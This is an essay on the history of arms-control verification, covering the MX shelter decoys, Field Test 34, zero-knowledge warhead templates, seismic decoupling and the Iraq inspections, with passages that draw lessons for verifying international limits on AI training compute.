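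After a missile's maintenance, the truck would visit every shelter in the cluster and either leave the missile or pretend to. Crews had to do the same things at every stop, with the same equipment and in the same time. If the truck was detectably different when it carried the missile, one hidden sensor at the midpoint of a cluster could show which half held it.

A single signal that the designers overlooked could endanger the whole force, and the Office warned that the United States might never learn that the Soviet Union had found it. The Air Force therefore had a harder task than an operator that uses decoys only to waste inspectors' time. Such an operator benefits even if its decoys fool only some inspectors for a while, but the MX decoys had to keep fooling a capable opponent for decades.

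#### Showing the number

The decoys had to deceive the Soviet Union as a potential attacker but still let it verify the number of missiles. The planners would therefore let it count each missile before hiding it. Workers would assemble each missile and its launcher slowly in the open, where satellites could watch. A single special road would lead from the assembly area to the clusters, and only a special vehicle could carry a missile along it. Earth barriers would then close off each cluster, so that adding or removing a missile would mean moving a bank of earth in view of the satellites. The Soviet Union would know that a cluster held one missile, but not which of the 23 shelters it was in.

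As an extra check, the shelters had removable plugs in their roofs. The truck would first take the missile to the cluster's maintenance building and leave a decoy in every shelter. Crews would then clear five feet of earth from the roofs, remove the plugs and leave the shelters open to satellites for two days, so the Soviet Union could confirm that no second missile was hidden among the decoys. The procedure took a week and did not reveal where the missile would be afterward, since it could return to any of the shelters. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, thought that the main counting method should already prevent undetected extra missiles and that the roof openings appeared unnecessary.

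The scheme depended on American definitions that the Soviet Union did not accept. According to *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of the Office's study, the Soviet Union held that every shelter was a missile launcher. SALT II would have limited each side to a combined 2,250 launchers and heavy bombers, so 4,600 shelters counted as launchers would have been more than twice the limit. The United States replied that a shelter could not fire anything without the separate launcher that travelled with the missile. The chapter also warns that such shelters would force negotiators to settle verification procedures in more detail than they ever had. The Senate never voted on SALT II, because Carter asked it to delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

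President Reagan rejected the shelters on 2 October 1981, citing strategic difficulties with any such system. He proposed putting the first missiles in strengthened silos while the government studied other options, including missile defences and aircraft on constant patrol. Local politics had made the shelters harder to justify. The Office expected 25,000 to 40,000 construction workers and as many as 250,000 newcomers in thinly populated desert, and thought that thousands of square miles of rangeland might become unproductive. According to *MX Deployment*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the new administration took office aware of these "troubling political questions". Medalia reports that critics of the silos saw every one as worth attacking, since there would be no decoys to draw fire. The United States eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing silos.

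The Air Force never ran the full-scale decoy tests it had scheduled for late 1982 and 1983, so nobody found out whether the decoys would have worked. The counting method is more useful today because it let the verifier watch a narrow passage that every item had to go through, instead of searching everywhere the items might be. A similar approach could work for AI chips if a verifier could record them as they left the factory, though chips are much easier to smuggle than a 71-foot missile.

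### Field Test 34

Warheads are harder to check than missiles because they are small and their casings reveal little. In 1963 the US Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set up a programme to test whether disarmament measures were technically feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The programme's largest exercise, Field Test 34, took place at four nuclear weapons plants between June and October 1967. The United States had offered to destroy some of its warheads and give the uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union did the same. Officials wanted to know whether foreign inspectors could confirm that the warheads were real, and how many secrets the inspectors would learn.

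The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's final report, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), describes an experiment with 40 real weapons, all due for retirement, and 32 fakes, divided into four identical batches of 18. The inspectors were 26 men, all but one of them serving military officers, and most worked in teams of two or four. They had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake. Each team had one of four levels of access at a time, and specialists recorded every classified fact that the inspectors could have seen at any point in the destruction process.

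| What inspectors could do | Real weapons identified | Fakes identified | All correct | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and weigh the weapon from outside | 85% | 3% | 48% | 34 |
| Also look through access doors and use Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 68% | 41 |
| Also take photographs and use neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 92% | 53% | 75% | 60 |
| Also study X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 80% | 112 |

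At the lowest level, inspectors did worse than if they had called every weapon real, which would have been correct 56 per cent of the time because ten of the 18 weapons in each batch were real. They passed as real 97 per cent of the fakes and only 85 per cent of the real weapons, so their verdicts carried almost no information. X-rays helped a great deal, but about a quarter of the weapons that inspectors passed with their help were still fakes. The 56 per cent and one-quarter figures would change with a different mixture of real and fake weapons.

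The organisers built four types of fake to fail at different points. All four contained real nuclear material, so a simple test for radioactivity could not expose them. The organisers expected a practice bomb to fail once inspectors could look inside it, a mock artillery shell to fail under gamma spectrometry, and a modified training bomb to fail under X-rays. The fourth, a converted training warhead from an anti-aircraft missile, was supposed to pass every check, so even with X-rays the organisers expected inspectors to catch only 75 per cent of the fakes. The inspectors caught 62 per cent.

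Nearly half of the 112 secrets came from the X-ray plates. Inspectors also worked out the dimensions of some weapons' nuclear cores from empty shipping containers, which were unclassified on their own. One team picked up a tiny radioactive sample from a work area that staff had supposedly cleaned, and analyzing it revealed classified information.

After the field work, the Agency gave weapons specialists the same evidence on paper and added a fifth level, at which inspectors could watch and measure the complete disassembly. At that level all the specialists' judgments were correct, although some were only 99 per cent sure that the weapons would explode with full force. Other experts scored how valuable each level's information would be to a foreign country. X-rays scored 97 on average and full disassembly 445. By this rough scale, raising accuracy from 80 to 100 per cent meant revealing information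 more than four times as valuable.

The Agency estimated that a purpose-built plant with universal tools, masked surfaces and thorough mixing of debris could reduce the number of secrets exposed at the lowest level from 34 to one. But inspectors at that level could not recognise a fake, and if inspections included X-rays, even this plant would expose 59 secrets.

### When the operator owns the laboratory

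The organisers also deceived the inspectors about the material that came out of the weapons. Inspectors analysed samples of uranium and plutonium in the plants' own laboratories, where staff had altered instruments and switched materials. The inspectors caught seven of 187 deceptive operations, or about 4 per cent. In the last round, three professional scientists from the company that ran the uranium plant caught none of the same deceptions.

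The inspectors' seven successes mostly depended on mistakes. One came when a technician mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed a part the night before. Three came from a single fault. The staff had added iron to some samples to mislead one test and had adjusted another instrument to hide most of it, but they adjusted it too far. It reported too little iron to be visible, yet the inspectors could see iron in the flask. It would be unwise to count on such disagreements between two kinds of evidence, since the same trick worked again once the staff had repaired the instrument.

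Experts who reviewed the results thought that an operator could overstate a sample's content of the key uranium isotope by about 5 per cent, and that skilled analysts would probably notice a larger exaggeration. The Agency's remedy was to give inspectors complete control of the laboratory. Any sensor that an operator owns and maintains poses the same problem, including those that supply data-centre telemetry.

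Accounting by weight was little better. For one batch, a team's figures for the weight entering and leaving the process differed by 800 pounds. The difference was about 3 per cent of the batch's weight but equal to 93 per cent of the nuclear material in it. Compute accounting at a large data centre has the same weakness.

*Project Cloud Gap* (1967), by staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, reported that X-rays had exposed a great deal of design information without assuring inspectors that the weapons were real. The staff saw no way to be certain short of firing them. They also noted that officials within the government had decided it did not matter whether the destroyed weapons were real, provided that the agreed amount of weapons-grade material went to peaceful uses. A state that filled a fake warhead with real uranium would still lose the uranium. When an agreement limits a resource that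 nobody can counterfeit, a state that builds a decoy gives up as much of that resource as one that complies honestly. The verifier still has to measure the resource, and in 1967 inspectors could not do that reliably in someone else's laboratory.

### Attributes, templates and information barriers

Later treaties reduced the number of missiles and launchers, and states could meet those limits without letting anyone confirm that a particular object was a warhead. An agreement to dismantle warheads would need such confirmation. Researchers have developed two main kinds of check, both of which measure radiation from a sealed container.

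An attribute check tests whether the object has a few agreed properties, typically that it contains plutonium, that the plutonium is weapons-grade, and that the plutonium's mass exceeds some minimum. The thresholds can be public, so a pass reveals little. But anything with these properties will pass, including a crude lump of plutonium in a box. The Field Test 34 fakes that contained plutonium would have passed the first test, and perhaps none of the others.

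A template check compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The detector records a detailed pattern from the object, such as the number of gamma rays at each energy, and checks whether it matches the reference warhead's. This is much harder to fool, because a substitute has to closely match the original. But the pattern is itself secret, since an expert could work out the warhead's design from it.

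Both checks therefore need an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement and shows the inspector only a result, often a green or red light. Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007. Both sides then have to trust the device. The operator worries that it stores or transmits the measurement, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch turns the light green. The deceptions in the 1967 laboratories were of the second type, and an inspector who saw only a light would have been even less likely to notice them.

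One partial answer is for the operator to supply several identical boxes. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes a different one away to dismantle, because the operator will not release a box that has measured a warhead. Aumann and Lindell's protocol for encrypted calculations works the same way. Dismantling a box reveals tampering only if the inspector's engineers can recognise it, which is difficult in a modern chip with billions of components.

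### Comparing warheads without measuring the secret

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a template check that avoids the problem by never recording the secret at all. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. (Cryptographers have since tried to apply such proofs to AI computations.)

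They explain it with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to convince Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. Suppose each cup holds 30. She secretly prepares two buckets with 70 marbles each. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. He finds 100 in both, as Alice had promised, and learns nothing about how many each cup held.

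If the cups are different, with 30 and 40 marbles, Alice can hide the difference by preparing buckets of 70 and 60, so that each total is 100. But Bob chooses which cup to pour into which bucket. Half the time he will pour the 30 into the 60 and the 40 into the 70, and find 90 and 110. Alice has an even chance of avoiding detection once, and less than one chance in a thousand of doing so ten times in a row.

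The warhead version uses neutrons in place of marbles. A machine fires a beam of high-energy neutrons at the object, and an array of detectors behind it counts those that pass through. Dense or thick parts block more neutrons, so the counts form an image like an X-ray, which is the secret to be protected. The detectors are small tubes of gel in which a passing neutron can leave a visible bubble. They contain no electronics that could hide a switch or store an image.

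The check then goes as follows, with invented numbers for one position in the array.

1. The two sides agree that every detector should finish with a total of 5,000 bubbles.
2. The operator knows that a genuine warhead would add 1,200 bubbles at this position, so it secretly loads the detector with 3,800 beforehand. It does the same for every other position and prepares two full sets of detectors, one for the reference warhead and one for the object under test.
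3. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which object.
4. The machine fires the same number of neutrons at both.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles.

If both objects are genuine, each detector shows about 5,000 bubbles and the picture is blank. The inspector could have predicted this result, and so learns only that the objects match.

Suppose the object is a fake that blocks fewer neutrons and adds 1,500 bubbles at this position. Its detector reaches 5,300 with the honest loading of 3,800. Chance typically moves a count of 5,000 by about 71 in either direction, so an excess of 300 is clear evidence of a mismatch. An operator can load the second set with 3,500 in advance to bring the fake's total to 5,000, but it cannot control who receives that set.

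| Inspector's choice | Reference warhead | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| Sets go where the operator hoped | 1,200 + 3,800 = 5,000 | 1,500 + 3,500 = 5,000 |
| Sets swapped | 1,200 + 3,500 = 4,700 | 1,500 + 3,800 = 5,300 |

As with the marbles, the operator has a one-in-two chance of escaping, and the odds against it double with each independent repetition.

Random variation in the counts could leak the secret. Neutron counts vary by about the square root of their average. If the operator loaded exactly 3,800 bubbles every time, only the 1,200 from the warhead would vary, by about 35. An inspector who saw many totals scattered by 35 instead of 71 could work out the 1,200. The operator therefore has to let the loaded number vary at random, as a neutron count would. The total then varies by about 71 whatever the warhead looks like.

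The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, with Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico, tried the method on arrangements of metal cubes, and the detectors distinguished matching arrangements from different ones. No one has published a test on a real warhead.

A fake could still pass inspection. A view from one side might miss a fake that blocks the same number of neutrons along each line, so the inspector has to choose the angle at random. High-energy neutrons also pass through different isotopes of uranium in much the same way, which could let an operator replace the valuable isotope with a cheap one. Later designs add lower-energy neutrons to detect this substitution.

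False alarms also pose a risk to honest operators. If a genuine warhead sits slightly out of position, the picture is no longer blank, and the pattern of differences may reveal part of the design. The operator therefore has good reason to rehearse, and to stop the test if something looks wrong. Inspectors would have to decide in advance whether to treat stopping as a refusal.

The most serious weakness is the reference warhead, because the method shows only that two objects match, and two identical fakes would pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest taking the reference from a missile on active duty, which the inspector picks at random and without warning. A state that relies on those missiles to deter an attack is unlikely to have put dummies on them. Inspectors would then need seals and continuous surveillance to make sure that nobody replaced the reference, or replaced a warhead that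 had passed the test before it could be destroyed.

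## Muffled nuclear explosions and the test-ban talks

An underground nuclear test sends out seismic waves that instruments in other countries can record. A verifier can therefore look for tests without entering the country, which it cannot do for warheads in a bunker. In the late 1950s, as the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all testing, American scientists asked whether a state could make those waves too weak to detect. The answer depends on the bomb's yield, the energy it releases, measured in tons or kilotons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

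### How a cavity muffles a bomb

In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits against the rock, and the explosion crushes and melts the rock and sends out strong seismic waves. If the same bomb hangs in a large air-filled cavity, most of its energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas, and the walls receive a much weaker push. Specialists call this decoupling. The decoupling factor is the bomb's true yield divided by the yield estimated from distant instruments, so with a factor of 70, a 700-ton bomb looks like a 10-ton one.

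Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation worked out the theory around 1960. The rock around the cavity must not crack, so Latter's rule limits the gas pressure P:

P ≤ ½ρgh

Here ρ is the density of the rock, g the acceleration of gravity and h the depth, so ρgh is the pressure from the weight of the rock overhead. A kilometre down in salt, that pressure is about 210 atmospheres, and the gas pressure may reach about 105. The gas pressure rises with the bomb's energy and falls with the cavity's volume, so doubling the yield requires doubling the volume. A one-kiloton bomb at that depth needs a cavity about 25 metres in radius, according to *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a review by the US National Research Council. Once the cavity is large enough for its walls to flex and spring back without permanent damage, enlarging it does not further reduce the seismic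 signal.

The United States tested the idea in a Mississippi salt dome. A 5.3-kiloton explosion called Salmon left a cavity about 17 metres in radius, and in 1966 a 380-ton nuclear explosion called Sterling was set off inside it. The cavity weakened Sterling's signal by a factor of 72, give or take 8, so it looked like an explosion of about five tons. Calculations before the test had predicted a factor of 125. Sterling is still the only nuclear explosion known to have come close to full decoupling.

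In 1976 the Soviet Union set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan, in a cavity 74 metres across left by a 64-kiloton explosion. Models adjusted to fit the Sterling test indicated that the cavity would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 50 to 65. Measurements at distant stations showed a factor of only 12 to 15, because the bomb was too large for its cavity, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion. People who warned about cheating continued to apply Sterling's factor of 70 to much larger bombs. The National Research Council rejects the claim that a 70-kiloton test could be disguised as a one-kiloton one, since nobody could fully decouple a bomb that size and the monitoring network would detect one kiloton anyway.

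### Earthquakes and mining blasts as cover

An operator could also try to hide a test under an earthquake. It would have to bury a bomb, wait perhaps years for a large shock nearby, and fire almost at once. Even then, analysts can separate the two by filtering for the frequencies in which a small explosion stands out. Another scheme was to fire a series of bombs so that their combined waves resembled an earthquake's. It was meant to fool an early method that compared waves of only two periods, about 1 second and 20 seconds, and it fails against modern instruments, which record a broad range of periods.

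Mining looked more promising as a source of false signals. American mines set off about 30 blasts of more than 50 tons every day, and in the early 1990s some experts worried that such blasts would swamp the monitors with false alarms. The blasts turned out to produce much weaker seismic signals than their size suggests, because miners fire a large charge as a rapid sequence of small ones, which breaks rock better. In the former Soviet Union, this practice typically cut the signal by a factor of 30 to 100.

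The same practice makes mining blasts poor cover, since a nuclear bomb releases its energy all at once and stands out from the sequence. A 1993 study concluded that a hidden explosion should not exceed 10 per cent of the total charge. For the largest routine blasts, the National Research Council puts the limit at 20 to 60 tons. At busy mines, the verifier can also compare a suspicious blast with records of earlier ones. In 1995, some signals from mine collapses at first resembled explosions. Analysts have since learned to tell them apart by the direction of the first movement, because an explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward and a collapse lets it fall inward.

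### Three inspections or seven

In 1963, seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks, and both countries went on testing underground for decades.

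The sampling formula from inspection games shows how much the four extra visits would improve the chance of reaching a test. Suppose that instruments left 50 unexplained tremors a year (an invented figure), one of which was a test. Three random inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. If better instruments cut the unexplained tremors to 12, three inspections would have a 25 per cent chance. Better seismology could therefore help the United States more than getting seven inspections instead of three.

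The formula cannot determine whether 14 per cent is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) retells the dispute to argue that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In his account of her argument, technical evidence limits what a reasonable person can claim, because instruments have detection limits and evasion has costs. Politicians still decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and some use real uncertainty to get the answer they want.

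Decoupling suited that purpose well. Opponents of a test ban could assume ideal rock, a perfect cavity and no leaks, and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters could stress how hard decoupling would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither could derive from them its standard for how much risk of cheating to accept.

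The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, far more than a cavity could hide. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, arguments over Soviet cheating still held it up in the Senate during the Reagan years. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

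### What an evader could still hide

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. By then decoupling had become harder to use, partly because seismologists had installed many more stations close to likely test areas. Decoupling muffles low-frequency waves most. For a fully decoupled 10-kiloton bomb, the calculated reduction in signal falls from a factor of 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at 10 cycles a second. High-frequency waves fade with distance, so seismologists can exploit this weakness only at stations within about 1,600 kilometres.

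An evader also has to dig the cavity. The cheapest method is to dissolve salt with fresh water, which takes about seven cubic metres of water for each cubic metre of cavity. A cavity with a 25-metre radius would need about 460,000 cubic metres, or more than 180 Olympic swimming pools, and the evader would then have to get rid of the brine. Verifiers can use satellites to look for the pumps and tanks, and satellite radar can detect small ground movements. Reusing an old test cavity avoids the digging, but verifiers know where the useful ones are. All eight Soviet cavities in salt that could fully decouple a kiloton are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan.

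A decoupled test must also keep its radioactive products from escaping. An ordinary test melts the surrounding rock, which helps to seal them in, but a decoupled test leaves existing cracks open. Detectors can now pick up much smaller traces of escaping gases such as xenon than they could a decade before the 2012 review. Hard rock contains these gases less well than salt because its cracks do not heal. It also muffles less well, reducing the seismic signal by factors of 20 to 40 in small chemical explosions, and no state is known to have tried a decoupled nuclear test in it.

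The National Research Council combined these factors to estimate the largest bomb that would have a given chance of being detected seismically. The figures below apply to geologically stable parts of Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America. In more active regions, the yields could be about four times larger.

| Stations used | Chance of detection | Ordinary test | Muffled in salt | Muffled in hard rock |
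|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1,600 km | 10% | 6 tons | 400 tons | 100–200 tons |
| Within 1,600 km | 90% | 20 tons | 1,600 tons | 400–900 tons |
| Distant only | 10% | 40 tons | 2,500 tons | 700–1,400 tons |
| Distant only | 90% | 90 tons | 6,200 tons | 1,700–3,600 tons |

Verifiers usually quote the 90 per cent figures, but a state that fears exposure would plan around the 10 per cent ones. The National Research Council concluded that, where regional stations operate, such a state would have to stay below one kiloton even with perfect muffling. Its 2002 review had put the worldwide limit at one or two kilotons. The salt column favours the evader, because it assumes a muffling factor of 70, which nobody has achieved with a bomb that large.

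A weapons programme usually needs several tests. An evader with a 90 per cent chance of hiding each test has a 73 per cent chance of hiding three and about a 35 per cent chance of hiding ten. The true risk of detection is probably lower, since a cavity that hid one explosion from the stations would be likely to hide the next. But the evader may not know whether it escaped, because a verifier that has detected a test can keep quiet about it.

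The smallest nuclear tests, with yields of a few kilograms, can take place inside a steel vessel, where remote instruments cannot detect them. The National Research Council accepted this gap because it could not identify any significant advantage a state would gain from tests below one ton. This reasoning matches Nitze's standard, under which the instruments need only be sensitive enough to detect militarily significant tests.

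### The disputed event of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the test ban. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (NPR, 2026) reports that a second official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the event's magnitude as 2.75 and saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion".

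By the formula behind the table, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of about 20 tons in stable rock or 50 tons in an active region. If the bomb was muffled in hard rock, like that at China's Lop Nur test site, its yield could have been anywhere from 400 tons to two kilotons. A small earthquake could also have that magnitude.

CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, reported two very small events twelve seconds apart. Its coordinates place them about 60 kilometres apart. The network can reliably identify tests of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far too small for CTBTO to assess their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a pattern of waves that fits an explosion. But earthquakes can look the same, particularly when the evidence comes from a single good station, and NORSAR would neither confirm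 nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite photographs did not settle the question either.

China called the accusation groundless. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna relied on the monitoring organisation's first statement. In that statement, quoted in JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), the organisation said its network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". This could be true even if China had conducted a test below the network's detection threshold, so it proves very little about such a test.

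The treaty provides for further checks in such cases only after it enters into force, which still requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had been raising their doubts in confidential talks with China (Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). Sixty years after Sterling, verifiers still lacked data. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026).

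### Daley's feedback loop

Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China declare large AI training runs in advance. Each side needs data about the other's computing to check compliance, but records of chip use could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. The inspected state therefore restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying.

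Daley argues that better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that finds a hidden training run in a set of records can also find other secrets there. States also have to consider what a rival might extract from stored data years later. Nuclear test monitoring raises espionage concerns too. China has held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground tests, on spying charges since November 2024, according to his supporters and a US senator cited in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026).

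The test-ban record supports only part of the loop. Seismic waves cross borders and reveal little besides the explosion itself, so for decades verifiers could reduce their doubts by adding seismic stations, many of them outside the country they were watching. Better instruments lowered the need for access during that time. The record gives more support to the political half of the loop. The yield that an evader could hope to hide shrank, yet the United States still has not ratified the treaty. Doubt about verification is only one of the reasons.

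AI fits the loop better than nuclear testing does. A data centre's heat and power consumption can be detected from outside, but they show only that chips are running, not what they are calculating. To learn more, the verifier has to inspect the site, where it faces the same problem as in Field Test 34, in which inspectors worked with instruments that the operator controlled. AI computation also has no known equivalent of the outward push that distinguishes an explosion from a collapsing mine, and an operator can rearrange arithmetic much more easily than it can change how rock moves.

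An AI operator can also rehearse evasion more easily, because it can practise in private, whereas a state that wanted to know whether its cavity would muffle an explosion had to set off a bomb and risk exposure. The significance of a given violation changes faster with AI. A 100-ton test is about as useful to a weapons designer now as it was in 1990, but as training methods improve, a run below the agreed threshold can produce a model that the threshold was meant to prevent.

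A verifier of AI limits has one advantage over a verifier of a test ban, because a large training run lasts for weeks, while an explosion is over in a fraction of a second.

Daley proposes two ways to slow the loop. The first, which he calls "filterability," is to design the monitoring system so that it separates the answer about compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what was collected and kept. He concedes that nobody has shown this to be possible against a hostile government. The second is to test methods of evasion before negotiators take fixed positions. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and trying out ideas that later went into the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. The group's history shows that joint technical work can come before political agreement, but Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds, perhaps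 starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

The decoupling dispute suggests that those exercises should include measured trials of evasion. Governments argued for half a century over this method of cheating with only one good measurement from a nuclear test, so each side relied on the assumptions it preferred. Trials of AI evasion cost far less than nuclear tests, so negotiators could start with hundreds of measurements, but publishing them in full would teach people how to cheat. For sensitive trials, Daley proposes that a panel trusted by both sides keep the methods secret and release its conclusions with their margins of error. Both governments would have to accept the same experts before they had agreed on anything else.

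## Weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, UN inspectors gained rights far beyond anything the test-ban negotiators had discussed. Security Council resolution 687 required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and the means of making them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, handled the nuclear part, and a new UN Special Commission handled the rest. Inspectors had the formal right to enter any place in Iraq and stop all movement in and out of it. Iraq still hid real programmes from them for several years, and later could not prove that it had almost nothing left to hide.

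### Hiding a real programme

Iraq's largest secret was an effort to enrich uranium, or raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. It relied mainly on calutrons, machines first used in the wartime Manhattan Project, which separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one by bending a beam of uranium ions with a magnet. Western experts had dismissed the method as obsolete. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), written by two of the inspectors, calls this a major intelligence error and estimates that the nuclear programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. The main enrichment factory, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had eight of its planned 70 separators running. At full capacity it could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year.

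Iraq had disguised its purchases by ordering the iron magnet cores from Europe in rough form and finishing them at home. It had developed the calutrons at Tuwaitha, a research centre the IAEA regularly inspected. The inspectors checked only the nuclear material Iraq had declared, so they missed the work in other buildings on the site.

On 18 April 1991 Iraq stated that it had nothing to declare, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Nine days later it declared the nuclear material that the agency already knew about. Meanwhile, crews buried uranium-enrichment magnets, dug them up and moved them again. At Tuwaitha they bulldozed rubble from neighbouring buildings into several structures to confuse inspectors.

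The factory at Tarmiya was harder to disguise. During the war an American plane diverted from another mission hit it with a few rockets, and hundreds of people then rushed to remove equipment. American planners concluded from this reaction that the building mattered. Inspectors who arrived in May found the machinery gone, but the power supply was large enough for a small town. An electrical engineer who fled Iraq during that first inspection described a huge calutron project.

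Until late June, the inspectors had given at least six hours' notice of each visit, and Iraq had frustrated every attempt to find the equipment. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at a military compound in Fallujah. Guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower inside the fence, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometres around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. When the UN demanded to see the trucks, Iraq assembled a substitute convoy. Because the inspectors had photographed the original, they could show that the substitute did not carry the same items, which took them two days to document. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment programme.

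Davis and Kay believe this was the first on-site inspection made without notice. It was an early example of challenge access, in which the verifier chooses an undeclared place and demands to enter it at short notice. The inspectors did not get into the compound in time, but the refusal and the photographs together established a violation. A verifier can use a refusal this way only if people or cameras are watching the exits.

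Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a bomb, and it kept moving the relevant papers ahead of the inspectors. In September a team of 45 searched two buildings in Baghdad at dawn. According to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports, Iraqi officials seized the documents from the first building, held them for about six hours and removed those on weapon design. The inspectors had kept a few, which proved that the site at Al Atheer was meant for developing and building nuclear weapons. At the second building, Iraqi forces held the team in the car park for four days, while inspectors read documents to headquarters by telephone. The team left with about 70,000 pages, and Iraq admitted the purpose of Al Atheer in October.

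Iraq made its last large disclosure in August 1995, after Hussein Kamil, who had run its weapons industries and ordered much of the hiding, fled the country. It released far more information about its centrifuges and bomb design, along with a large cache of documents from a farm. A defector of his rank threatened the whole cover story because Iraq could not know what he would tell the inspectors.

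Some of the concealment worked. Iraq demolished the laboratory where it had tried to enrich uranium chemically, and the inspectors never established how much work it had done there. Demolition can hide the scale of a programme even if it draws attention to the site.

### Destroying weapons without witnesses

In 1991 Iraq also secretly destroyed much of its undeclared stock of missiles and of chemical and biological weapons. It invited no inspectors and kept too few records to prove later what it had done. Charles Duelfer headed the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. He said the regime had been careful to avoid written records (PBS 2004). Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of the decisions to destroy weapons and stop work.

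Iraq had therefore removed the evidence that would have helped it most. Inspectors could estimate what Iraq had once made or bought and subtract what it could account for, but they could not tell whether it had destroyed or hidden the rest. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies used such gaps to estimate that Iraq still had "up to a few dozen" Scud-type missiles. The Survey Group found that Iraq had none after 1991.

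By 1998 the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still produce a meaningful amount of material for a weapon. It also warned that finding no sign of forbidden work did not show that there was none. Iraq had weakened its case by claiming to have abandoned its nuclear programme in April 1991 and then hiding the programme's remaining documents and equipment until at least August 1995. An observer could easily mistake this for concealment of an active programme.

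Duelfer's 2004 report concluded that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous about his weapons, mainly to deter Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reports that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Duelfer also found that Saddam wanted to end UN sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons later. A state in this position wants inspectors to believe that it is harmless and its neighbour to believe that it is dangerous, but both can hear everything it says.

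Historians disagree about how much of Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons was planned. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) draws on Iraqi records to dispute the claim that Saddam used ambiguity to deter Iran. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) stresses that further revelations made it unlikely that sanctions would be lifted, but continued denial also kept them in place. Admitting past deception would also have strengthened the case for war, and the leadership had trouble making its own subordinates cooperate with inspectors. On this account, fear and poor organisation can make a state look deceptive.

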